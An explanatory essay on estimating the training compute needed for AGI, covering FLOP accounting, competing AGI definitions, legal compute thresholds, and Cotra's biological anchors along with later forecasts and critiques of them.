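# Can the compute needed for AGI be defined? The dispute over compute thresholds as a measure of general intelligence

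## What compute, capability and general intelligence mean here

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work. Today's AI systems learn by doing an enormous amount of arithmetic on data, called "compute". Each year for more than a decade, developers have used several times as much compute on their largest models as the year before, and the models have become more capable. This trend raises the question of how much compute it would take to build AGI.

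Forecasters have tried to estimate how much compute AGI would need, some from biological anchors such as the processing in a human brain. Legislators in the European Union and California have written fixed amounts of compute into AI laws to identify models that deserve closer attention. Critics of both efforts point out that better algorithms keep lowering the compute a given capability needs, and that neither "compute" nor "general intelligence" has one agreed meaning.

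### Counting the arithmetic

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step on numbers, such as one addition or one multiplication. The total number of FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures a machine's speed. The two are easy to confuse. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of NVIDIA's A100, a chip for AI data centres. Its top speed is 312 trillion FLOP/s, so one chip running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Doubling the number of chips or the running time doubles the total. The American executive order of 2023, since revoked, used both quantities, with one reporting rule for models above a total number of operations and another for computing clusters above a certain speed.

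A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them until the model does its task well. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce the weights. Inference compute is the FLOP used to run the model afterwards, including any long reasoning before it answers.

For language models, engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or a piece of one), and D is the number of tokens in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. N counts only the parameters in use because many recent models send each token through only part of the network. The formula ignores the arithmetic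 that relates tokens to one another, which adds little unless the texts are very long.

Training a model that uses 10^11 parameters per token on 2 × 10^13 tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is just above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and about an eighth of California's threshold of 10^26. Ten thousand A100s running at top speed would need a little over six weeks. In practice they would take longer, because chips never sustain their top speed for a whole training run.

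The same model needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token at inference. It would have to process 6 × 10^13 tokens, three times its training data, before inference had cost as much as training. A popular model can get there. Heavy use by a single customer adds up too, as Boaz Barak, in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), worked out for an AI that replaces an office worker. Matching the pace of human speech takes about 10,000 runs of the model per hour. Barak raised that to between 100,000 and a million, because the system would also have to think before it spoke and choose the best of many attempts. (Barak counts one operation per parameter where the formula above counts two. Estimates in this field often differ by whole orders of magnitude, that is, factors of ten, so a factor of two rarely matters.)

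### From compute to loss, and from loss to capability

A language model's basic training task is to predict the next token of a text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text it was not trained on. The loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as compute, parameters and data grow. A common form is L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is the floor that the loss approaches as N and D grow, which comes from the unpredictability of language itself. Researchers fit the constants on small training runs and use the formula to predict the loss of a large one.

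Developers can also use such fits to decide how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. In the best-known result, which Barak relies on, the training data should double whenever the model's size doubles. By the 6ND formula, a model ten times as large then takes a hundred times as much compute to train.

People care about capability, meaning what a system can do on real tasks, but loss is only loosely tied to it. Heim and Koessler say only that improvements in loss tend to go along with improvements in capability. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues write in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, that it is hard to say how compute turns into capability. They note that scaling laws have predicted well over limited ranges and that simple ones sometimes break down. In 2022, Barak observed that scores on a large collection of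 tests rose roughly with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in size added a similar number of points. Barak guessed that anyone who had built a virtual sixth-grader should expect a virtual seventh-grader the next year, not an Einstein. No scaling law covers the further step from scores like these to general intelligence.

### Several bars for general intelligence

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said much the same about the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that month that it was premature to declare AGI achieved (Constantin, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, 2026). They disagreed even though all three could see the same test results. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent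 Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI.

The best-known attempt at a scale is "Levels of AGI", which Morris and other Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023. They separate performance (how well a system does a task, compared with people) from generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do that well). *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes the levels. A "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues placed the general systems of the time at "Emerging", the level below Competent. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, counts as a Virtuoso, but a narrow one. *Definitional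 alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the scheme places systems along these two dimensions but offers no single threshold. Anyone estimating the compute needed for AGI therefore has to choose a level first.

Genewein and colleagues choose "Competent", which they read as median human level on most cognitive tasks. This reading shifts the threshold slightly, from the median of skilled adults to the median of all people. They don't think the exact threshold matters. Their reference point is the Legg-Hutter score, an agent's average performance over all computable tasks with more weight on the simpler ones, and on that scale intelligence is a continuum. This seems fine for a report about life after AGI, but a compute estimate needs a specific threshold. Without one, more compute just produces more intelligence, and there is no particular amount at which that intelligence becomes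 general.

Legg, who co-wrote the report, also speaks of "minimal AGI", by which he means an agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and expects one within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He suggests testing for this by training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Very few humans would pass this test. When Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika opened the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI, they too required AGI to have all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Within one year, then, Legg used the same term for "most tasks" and for "all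 capabilities". A system with one persistent weakness would fail the stricter definition, and the three directors wrote that current systems still failed at some basic tasks.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, the paper takes ten areas of ability from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed, and gives each 10% of a total score. A system that reaches 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. A system could reach 90% and still be unable to retain anything it learns, so the percentage is a poor guide to how much work remains.

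Google DeepMind's own follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also uses ten faculties, but it produces a profile instead of a single total. It compares a system on each faculty with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. It describes one system above the sample's median on all ten faculties and another at the 99th percentile on all ten. People might call either one AGI, and nobody has shown that the two need similar amounts of compute. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists an even stricter definition, under which the AI must outdo the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

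Several compute forecasts are about transformative AI rather than AGI. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, so it is defined by its effects, not its abilities. A system might be transformative despite gaps in its abilities, or might match a well-educated adult but cost too much to run to be transformative. Hendrycks and colleagues make this distinction explicitly and say they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI. Barak found people using "AGI" for AI that passes exams, AI that does the work of an above-average employee, AI that changes the work of a large part of the population, and conscious or malicious superintelligence. Barak thought only the second and third were worth quantifying, and considered a system that costs $1,000 an hour to run unlikely to replace workers on a large scale, however clever it is.

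*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the definitions given by Hendrycks, Hassabis and Morris, partly on the ground that human cognition is not very general itself. It favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Anyone who accepts this would have to ask how much compute a system needs to learn at a given speed, which is a different quantity from the compute it needs to pass a fixed set of tests.

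### What a definite answer would have to fix

"AGI takes so many FLOP" is therefore an incomplete sentence. To complete it, a forecaster has to settle at least five things.

- The bar comes first, and a name is not enough. It needs the tasks, the people for comparison and the percentile.
- The estimate needs a year, because algorithms improve. Genewein and colleagues use a threefold gain per year as a cautious figure for training. At that rate the compute for a fixed capability falls by a factor of about 240 in five years. Some authors work in effective compute instead, which is actual compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year. They then have to name the reference year.
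- The formula 6ND counts tokens and takes no account of what is in them. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, reviews work in which researchers removed duplicates and weak material from the training data and got by with less compute. An estimate has to state what data it assumes.
- Performance depends on the inference budget and on the software around the model. The AGI Society cites results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test that drops an AI into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. The model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The training compute was the same in both cases. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, tools included, though they concede that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when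 handed a calculator.
- An estimate needs a probability of success. The compute that gives a one-in-ten chance of AGI could be orders of magnitude below the compute that makes it nearly certain. Barak's rough numbers from 2022 show how quickly uncertainty grows: a model of ten trillion parameters would cost about $50 billion to train, and one of a hundred trillion about $5 trillion. Barak could not say which size the job required.

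A complete claim might be that, with the algorithms and data of 2026, a training run of a stated size has an even chance of producing a system that beats the human median on all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties, within a stated limit on inference compute per task. Such a claim could turn out true or false, though the evidence may not support any particular number in it.

### The forecaster's question and the lawmaker's

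A forecaster can estimate the compute needed for AGI as a range spanning many orders of magnitude and revise it a month later. But a lawmaker setting a compute threshold has to choose one number, which stays in force until someone amends it. A company can calculate before training whether it will exceed that threshold.

Lawmakers may set compute thresholds without any interest in AGI. European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the European Commission and assess the dangers. Heim and Koessler defend such a threshold as an initial filter. Models that exceed it would get a closer look, and any further action should depend on better evidence, such as tests of what the model can do. A crude measure may be good enough for that purpose, but it will still burden harmless models if the threshold is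 too low and miss dangerous ones if it is too high.

Hooker complains that policymakers have never justified 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. Even a perfect forecast of the compute needed for AGI would not justify the choice, because a model could help with serious cyberattacks long before it matched people at everything, and a legislator worried about that would want a much lower threshold. A threshold can also be useful even if nobody ever works out how much compute AGI needs. But as algorithms improve, forecasts go out of date and more capable models fall below the legal threshold.

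## The view that the compute needed for AGI can be estimated

Forecasters who estimate the compute needed for AGI accept that the figure falls as algorithms improve, so they estimate it for a fixed set of algorithms. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, Tom Davidson assumes that experts in 2020 could have trained AGI with that year's ideas and algorithms if they had been given enough compute and two to five years to experiment with it and design a training run. He calls the amount of compute highly uncertain and very large compared with the biggest training runs of the time.

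On this view, the number is meaningful even though nobody can run this experiment. An engineer can similarly estimate how much fuel a 1960s rocket would have needed to reach Mars, though no such rocket flew. The forecaster gives a probability distribution, which may cover twenty orders of magnitude.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, set the pattern for these estimates. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. Her bar was economic: a model that would speed up growth about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to 30%. The method, as Anson Ho explained in Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, treats compute as a key bottleneck to AI progress. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that studies trends in AI.)

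The framework requires its user to assume very little. One reader, commenting on Cotra's announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), argued that even someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can use it. Such a person would put most of their probability on enormous amounts of compute and replace the trend in algorithms with a trend in data collection. This is a fair defence, but it also means that the resulting estimate depends almost entirely on the inputs.

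Cotra bases her estimate mainly on the human brain, which has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each passing on a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, reviewed the evidence on how much arithmetic would match this activity. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), a shorter exercise that draws on both reports, gives Carlsmith's most compelling range as 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second of brain activity. Cotra took 10^15 as her central figure and raised it to 10^16 for a transformative model, because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's.

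This is the compute needed to run the model for one "subjective second", a second of its experience at human speed. To estimate training compute from this, Cotra first had to estimate the number of parameters. Existing networks use between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and she expected a transformative model to run between 0.1 and 10 times per subjective second. She settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

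The training compute is then a product of three terms:

training FLOP = (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per data point) × (number of data points)

The number of data points grows as the number of parameters raised to the power of about 0.8. Cotra based this on theory and on how existing models scale. She called the middle term the effective horizon length, meaning how much experience a model must go through before it gets useful feedback on its performance. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word, but it might be years for a skill like running a company.

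Cotra's median for a "medium" horizon is about nine subjective hours, or 32,000 seconds. Her median training compute for this horizon is 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which implies roughly 10^14 data points (10^16 × 32,000 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^34). The median is 10^31 FLOP for a "short" horizon of around half a minute and 10^38 FLOP for a "long" horizon of around a year.

Horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. Her argument for a long horizon starts with how slowly models learn. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, trained on about 3,000 years' worth of human reading. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, practised for 400,000 subjective years, while a professional player trains for a few. A model that transforms the economy would probably have to learn new skills on the job about as efficiently as people do, so training would have to select for that ability. Evolution selected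 for it over generations that lasted months or years. Telling which of two similar models learns better might require watching both for about that long.

She also gave reasons to expect a shorter horizon. A supervisor who knows which actions lead to good results later can reward them at once, as parents do with homework. Developers might train a model on single steps of reasoning and then chain the steps together. OpenAI's system for the game Dota became a strong player with a horizon of about two minutes, though a match takes around twenty. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* goes further and conjectures that whatever a brain does in one second is a complete cognitive step, and that a model can build long plans by repeating such steps.

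*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a later study by an Epoch AI researcher, tried to test the link between horizon length and training compute. Its weaker conclusion was that forecasters can't use the link in practice, because horizon length is hard to measure and techniques such as training on easier tasks first save compute. In toy experiments with handwritten digits, part of the data requirement grew with the horizon and part did not, so simply multiplying by the horizon could overstate the compute needed. This matters because horizon length alone accounts for a difference of seven orders of magnitude between the lowest and highest of Cotra's neural-network estimates.

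Cotra's three other anchors rely on different quantities from biology.

The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds (32 years), it comes to 10^24 FLOP, only about ten times what AlphaStar's training used. Cotra multiplied this figure by a thousand, partly because models need far more data than children and partly because babies may inherit useful expectations about faces, objects and language. She still found the result implausibly low, because if so little compute were enough, some rich company would already have trained a transformative model.

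For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the long horizon and the brain-sized amount of compute to run the model, but cut the parameters to 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome, on the idea that evolution searched over compact genomes instead of whole brains. She doubted that researchers could copy this quickly. If they could, training a model to pick up a new video game as fast as a person would have cost around $2 million in 2020, and nobody had done it.

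The evolution anchor adds up the computation performed by every animal brain since the first neurons appeared about 10^16 seconds ago. She assumed an average population of 10^21 creatures the size of a nematode, a tiny worm, each performing about 10^4 FLOP/s. That gives 10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 FLOP.

| Anchor | Median training compute, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
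| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| More than any of these | no estimate | 10% |

A correction raised the lifetime figure from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. Cotra ruled out everything below 10^23 FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run, and discounted amounts between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller discounts for larger amounts, because companies could already afford runs near the bottom of that range and had not produced a transformative model. The correction removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime distribution and 10% in the short-horizon one.

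The weights are Cotra's judgement, and she said that others' intuitions might differ. She left only 10% above the evolution anchor because she thought machine learning was already far more efficient than natural selection. AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than all those ancestral brains performed in one second, which was too little for evolution to produce a comparable ability.

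Some later accounts, including Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), give the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP. This figure may come from a separate estimate by Ege Erdil, which *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) lists alongside Cotra's. Erdil took all the energy the Earth has received from the Sun and converted it to computation at the greatest efficiency physics allows. Ahuja and Schmidt repeated this with the efficiency of a human brain and of a human body, and got 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40, close to Cotra's number. I wouldn't call that agreement strong support, though, since another critic wanted to simulate the whole Earth molecule by molecule and arrived at 10^60.

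### From FLOP to a date

To turn the distribution into a forecast, Cotra added trends in algorithms, hardware prices and spending.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress on OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* (2020), which found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, a halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving, every two to three years, because she reasoned that researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on reducing the compute needed for a transformative model that did not yet exist. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

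Here is the medium-horizon anchor with those trends, using a halving time of 2.5 years for algorithms as well.

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | Affordable compute | Compute required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^33 |
| 2035 | 6 × 10^18 | $32 billion | 2 × 10^29 | 5 × 10^32 |
| 2045 | 1 × 10^20 | $440 billion | 4 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^31 |

The two quantities cross around 2044, and the budget reaches the 1% ceiling by 2045. A halving time for algorithms of two years would move the crossing to 2042, and one of three years to 2046. Cotra's own model also lets the trends level off, which makes its dates somewhat later.

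The full model does this for every amount of compute in the distribution. The probability for a given year is the share of the distribution that a developer could afford by then. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) reports the results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. These are the odds that someone could train the AI system. Regulation or a lack of data could delay it, and a cheaper route could bring it sooner. Cotra guessed that such factors roughly cancelled out.

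Cotra's model gives very different answers depending on its inputs. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her conservative, best-guess and aggressive odds of transformative AI by 2036 as 2%, 18% and 45%. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her figures with those of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters expected the largest training run in 2024 to cost about $35 million. With their inputs for hardware prices and spending, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. The superforecasters' own median was 3.75%, so they evidently disagreed with something in the model besides its price and spending trends.

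Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the biological anchors method but still found it useful. He argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that it should be used to set limits on those timelines. This seems like the most defensible reading of the evolution anchor in particular. If evolution produced human intelligence with 10^41 FLOP and no foresight, engineers probably need less, and it matters little whether the true figure is 10^40 or 10^42. This argument is a much weaker defence of the method's median date.

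### Davidson, the direct approach and Barnett

Davidson's model keeps Cotra's basic structure and works in effective compute, with 2020 as the reference year. Its main addition is a feedback loop in which AI systems that fall short of AGI do part of the work of AI research, speeding up progress in algorithms and hardware and bringing AGI closer. According to Alexander, this moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. The model also separates two thresholds that forecasters often merge, setting the compute for full automation at ten times the compute for transformative AI. In one aggressive setting, with a median requirement of 10^31 FLOP, full automation arrives around 2034.

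Epoch AI's "direct approach", which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed in 2023, estimates the compute needed for AGI without using the brain as a reference. It is based on the idea that if a model imitates experts' writing so well that nobody can tell the difference over the length of a whole task, such as writing a scientific paper, then it can do that task about as well as they can. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines this approach with adjustable trends in investment, hardware and algorithms.

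Scaling laws can be used to estimate how much compute a model needs to pass as human over a text of a given length. In the formula for pretraining loss, the gap between the loss and its floor, E, measures how far the model's predictions are from real human text. It also equals the average evidence per token, to a perfect judge, that the writer is a machine. To pass as human over a text ten times as long, the model must therefore make the gap ten times smaller. The forecaster chooses a length, works out the required gap, solves for the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), and calculates the training FLOP as 6ND.

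The result is an upper bound, because imitating people is only one way to learn a task and may be an inefficient one. It is also very sensitive to the chosen length. With both of the formula's exponents near 0.3, halving the gap takes about a hundred times as much compute. These gaps are also much smaller than those of the models used to fit the formula, so the estimate depends on the formula continuing to hold. Epoch AI presents the model as an illustration of what well-informed extrapolation might predict.

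The distribution from this method peaked near 10^35 FLOP. Because it was an upper bound, Barnett did not adopt it as his own view. His 2023 distribution was centred at about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, and had a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. If it is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, it gives a two-in-three chance that the answer lies between 10^29 and 10^35 FLOP, and a 95% chance that it lies between 10^26 and 10^38. Training GPT-4 took about 10^25 FLOP. One reader thought 10^29 was a more reasonable guess for AGI.

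Barnett's case also shows how much a forecast date can depend on factors other than the compute estimate. He expected transformative AI within about 15 years if nothing delayed it. After allowing for regulation and for the chance that the model was wrong, he moved his median to 20 to 30 years away.

These figures use different base years, so they can't be compared directly. Barnett's 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms would be about 2 × 10^32 with 2020 algorithms at Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, or about 3 × 10^33 if algorithms improve threefold a year. Both values lie between Cotra's short-horizon and medium-horizon medians. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* instead estimates how much compute a project could afford over the next 20 to 50 years. Its estimate, 10^28 to 10^34 FLOP for budgets of $1 billion to $100 billion, overlaps with much of this range.

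The central estimates are fairly close, considering how wide the distributions are. But Davidson built on Cotra's framework, and Epoch AI describes its own work as most similar to hers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Others who start from different assumptions about learning get very different answers. Steven Byrnes, for example, expects the eventual requirement to be far lower.

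### How the 2020 parameters held up

In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's parameters against Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years. Most of the check also applies to Cotra's forecast. Alexander reports that both forecasters came close on spending and hardware prices. This was impressive, because few people in 2020 expected anything like the data-centre boom that followed, and the superforecasters' estimate of $35 million was far too low.

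The forecasters were much further off on effective compute. They had expected it to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, though Cotra expected spending to climb faster before 2025 than in the long-run trend used above. It grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year. Physical compute alone grew by a factor of 3.6, as much as they had expected from hardware and algorithms together. Part of the difference came from longer training runs, which both had left out, but most of it came from algorithms, which improved about threefold a year instead of the 1.3 times the forecasters had assumed.

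Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and that many readers would want to change her assumption about them. Alexander's explanation is that AlexNet was the wrong yardstick, because researchers had already found most of the easy efficiency gains on its task, while frontier models still had plenty of room for improvement.

Cotra's decision to slow the trend down accounts for a little under a third of the error in this parameter, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the AlexNet evidence accounts for the rest. OpenAI's figure, a halving every 16 months, is a gain of about 1.7 times a year, so her estimate would still have been well below 3 if she had used that figure unchanged.

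Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The medium-horizon anchor of 3 × 10^34 FLOP is about 10^11 times as much.

- At 3.6 times a year, effective compute covers that distance in about 20 years, by 2040.
- With only the algorithmic rate corrected, growth is about 8.4 times a year and the date is 2032.
- At the full 10.7 times a year, the date is 2031.

This simple version ignores the ceiling on spending and assumes every trend continues unchanged, but its result is close to Crox's own. With Epoch AI's numbers, Davidson's model gives 2030 as the date for AGI.

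By the same arithmetic, the choice of anchor mattered less than critics supposed. Replacing the medium horizon with the long one raises the compute requirement by a factor of about 3,000, but at a growth rate of 10.7 times a year, that adds less than three and a half years to the forecast. Alexander notes that Cotra's results barely change if one drops every anchor except the medium horizon, because the high and low ones cancel out.

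Alexander is less convincing on horizon length. Cotra's horizon is the time between pieces of feedback in training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead measures how long tasks can get before finished models start to fail at them, based on the time a skilled person needs. By early 2026 that length was approaching a day. Alexander concludes that Cotra's "seconds" anchor is ruled out, since AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and is still not AGI. But we can't infer from METR's results which horizon AGI requires, because a model trained with short horizons might well complete long tasks. Cotra listed this possibility among her reasons for expecting short horizons.

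The check also doesn't test the 2020 requirement itself, because nobody has trained a system that everyone accepts as AGI and then added up the FLOP. It measures how fast developers are approaching the requirement but gives very little evidence of where the requirement lies, except at the low end. If effective compute kept growing at 10.7 times a year through 2026, the largest training runs have now reached about 5 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, well past the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28. Yet the world economy is not growing at 30% a year, which counts against the lifetime anchor as an estimate for Cotra's bar, though someone with a lower bar for AGI could read the same evidence as support for the anchor.

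Cotra's model had one badly wrong parameter and missed by some twenty years. Alexander finds this encouraging because Cotra had split the forecast into separate, measurable parts, so Crox could find the part that failed and replace it. A bare forecast of "2052" would have left nothing to repair. I think that's right, but a model of this kind is only as good as its worst estimate of a fast-growing quantity, and Cotra spent the least time on that estimate. Before Crox's check, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had pointed out that the model treated algorithmic efficiency and the price of compute as fixed values instead of uncertain ones, which made the results look more certain than they were. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected biological anchors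 altogether.

Fixing the algorithms at 2020 gives AGI's compute a clear definition, but anyone using the figure later has to adjust it for algorithmic progress, and an error in the assumed rate of progress carries over into the result. Cotra's medium-horizon figure of 3 × 10^34 FLOP would have fallen to about 6 × 10^33 by 2026 at the rate she assumed, but to about 4 × 10^31 at the measured rate, which is 150 times lower.

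## The view that no fixed amount of compute marks general intelligence

A forecaster takes a 150-fold error to mean that one parameter needs a better value. Some critics conclude more broadly that "the compute needed for AGI" is not a definite quantity, or that nobody can know it until AGI exists. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues for the second claim from the history of AI. Other arguments draw on the theory of computation, the uneven abilities of AI systems, or the fact that one FLOP can accomplish more than another.

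### Compute as a function of knowledge

Yudkowsky made his case in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an invented dialogue in which he argues with several generations of forecasters. The first is Hans Moravec, a roboticist who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. Moravec had studied the retina, estimated that the whole brain performs about 10^13 operations per second, and projected when supercomputers would reach that speed. Supercomputers reached it in time, but human-level AI did not follow.

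Yudkowsky's explanation is that the date depends on three things, and Moravec could chart only one of them. AGI becomes possible in the first year t in which

C(t) ≥ R(k(t))

Here C is the compute available, k is what people know about building minds, and R is the compute a builder needs with that knowledge. C follows a steady trend. k grows too, but nobody has a good measure of it, and Yudkowsky says "we know almost nothing" about R. Biology supplies a single value, the amount of compute evolution needed using methods very unlike an engineer's.

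Yudkowsky illustrates this with electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and neurons use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their operations sounds more reasonable only because we know less about how brains compute than about how they use energy.

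Karnofsky found the analogy unfair because AI systems had improved steadily as their compute grew, and had begun to succeed at vision and speech as their compute came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. More electricity helps mainly by allowing more computation. This is a good reason to forecast with compute instead of watts, but it doesn't show that engineers need as much compute as the brain uses to build general intelligence.

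The anchors face a harder problem when applied to the past. If better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two to three years, as Cotra assumed, then methods became roughly 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Researchers with 2006 methods and 50 times the compute should therefore have been able to match the AI of 2021. Yudkowsky doubts that they could have come close. In 2006, researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks more than a few layers deep. The winning entry in the 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, combined 107 separate models because nobody had a standard way to get better results by putting that much effort into one larger model. With some states of knowledge, then, extra compute barely helps, and a halving time cannot describe an advance that makes a task possible with a large amount of compute when no amount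 would have been enough before.

A builder who doesn't understand intelligence could still produce it with enough compute. Yudkowsky imagines someone in 1960 with an unlimited computer, who could have run an evolutionary contest among programs until intelligent ones appeared, using perhaps 10^43 operations. On Cotra's figures, gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error, cut that by about ten orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky expects further discoveries to lower the requirement towards what a single brain uses, and eventually below it. He imagines the limit as a textbook from the future that explains how to build AGI on a home computer from 1995.

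As Alexander relayed in *Open Thread 422*, a reader named David Schneider-Joseph noticed in 2026 that Cotra had based her allowance for inefficient human designs on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons had little to do with the machine learning of 2020, and would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later. This helps Yudkowsky's case, because it means one input to an estimate "with 2020 algorithms" barely depended on the algorithms of 2020. Other inputs did depend on them, including the rate at which data needs grow with model size, which Cotra took partly from existing models.

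### Bounding the answer instead of pinpointing it

Karnofsky concedes much of this. He doubts that anyone will build transformative AI by the brute-force trial and error that the anchors describe, and he accepts that a breakthrough could make the method's huge training runs unnecessary. He doesn't read the anchors as a best guess, because they leave out influences that are almost certain to matter, whereas a climate model tries to include every major influence on temperature.

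Karnofsky reads estimates of the compute needed for AGI as upper limits. If one route to AGI needs a given amount of compute, the least demanding route needs at most that much, and new discoveries can only lower the figure. He used the years in which the various routes become affordable to set loose bounds on the date of transformative AI: at least a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He could sympathise with estimates for 2060 anywhere between 25% and 75%, but not with estimates outside that range.

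A compute estimate can serve as an upper bound only if the method it assumes would work, and Yudkowsky suspected that this one would not. He guessed that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4, which did not yet exist. His imagined opponents object that if the method might fail, the true requirement could be higher than the estimate, so he can't also call the estimate a predictable overestimate. Yudkowsky admits that there is "some justice to that". He replies that the anchors tell us very little, and that his belief that Cotra's dates are too late rests on other grounds.

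Nobody has run his exact experiment, because developers changed the design as they scaled up. But neural networks trained by gradient descent have far surpassed GPT-4, so the assumption behind the bound looks more plausible now than it did in 2021.

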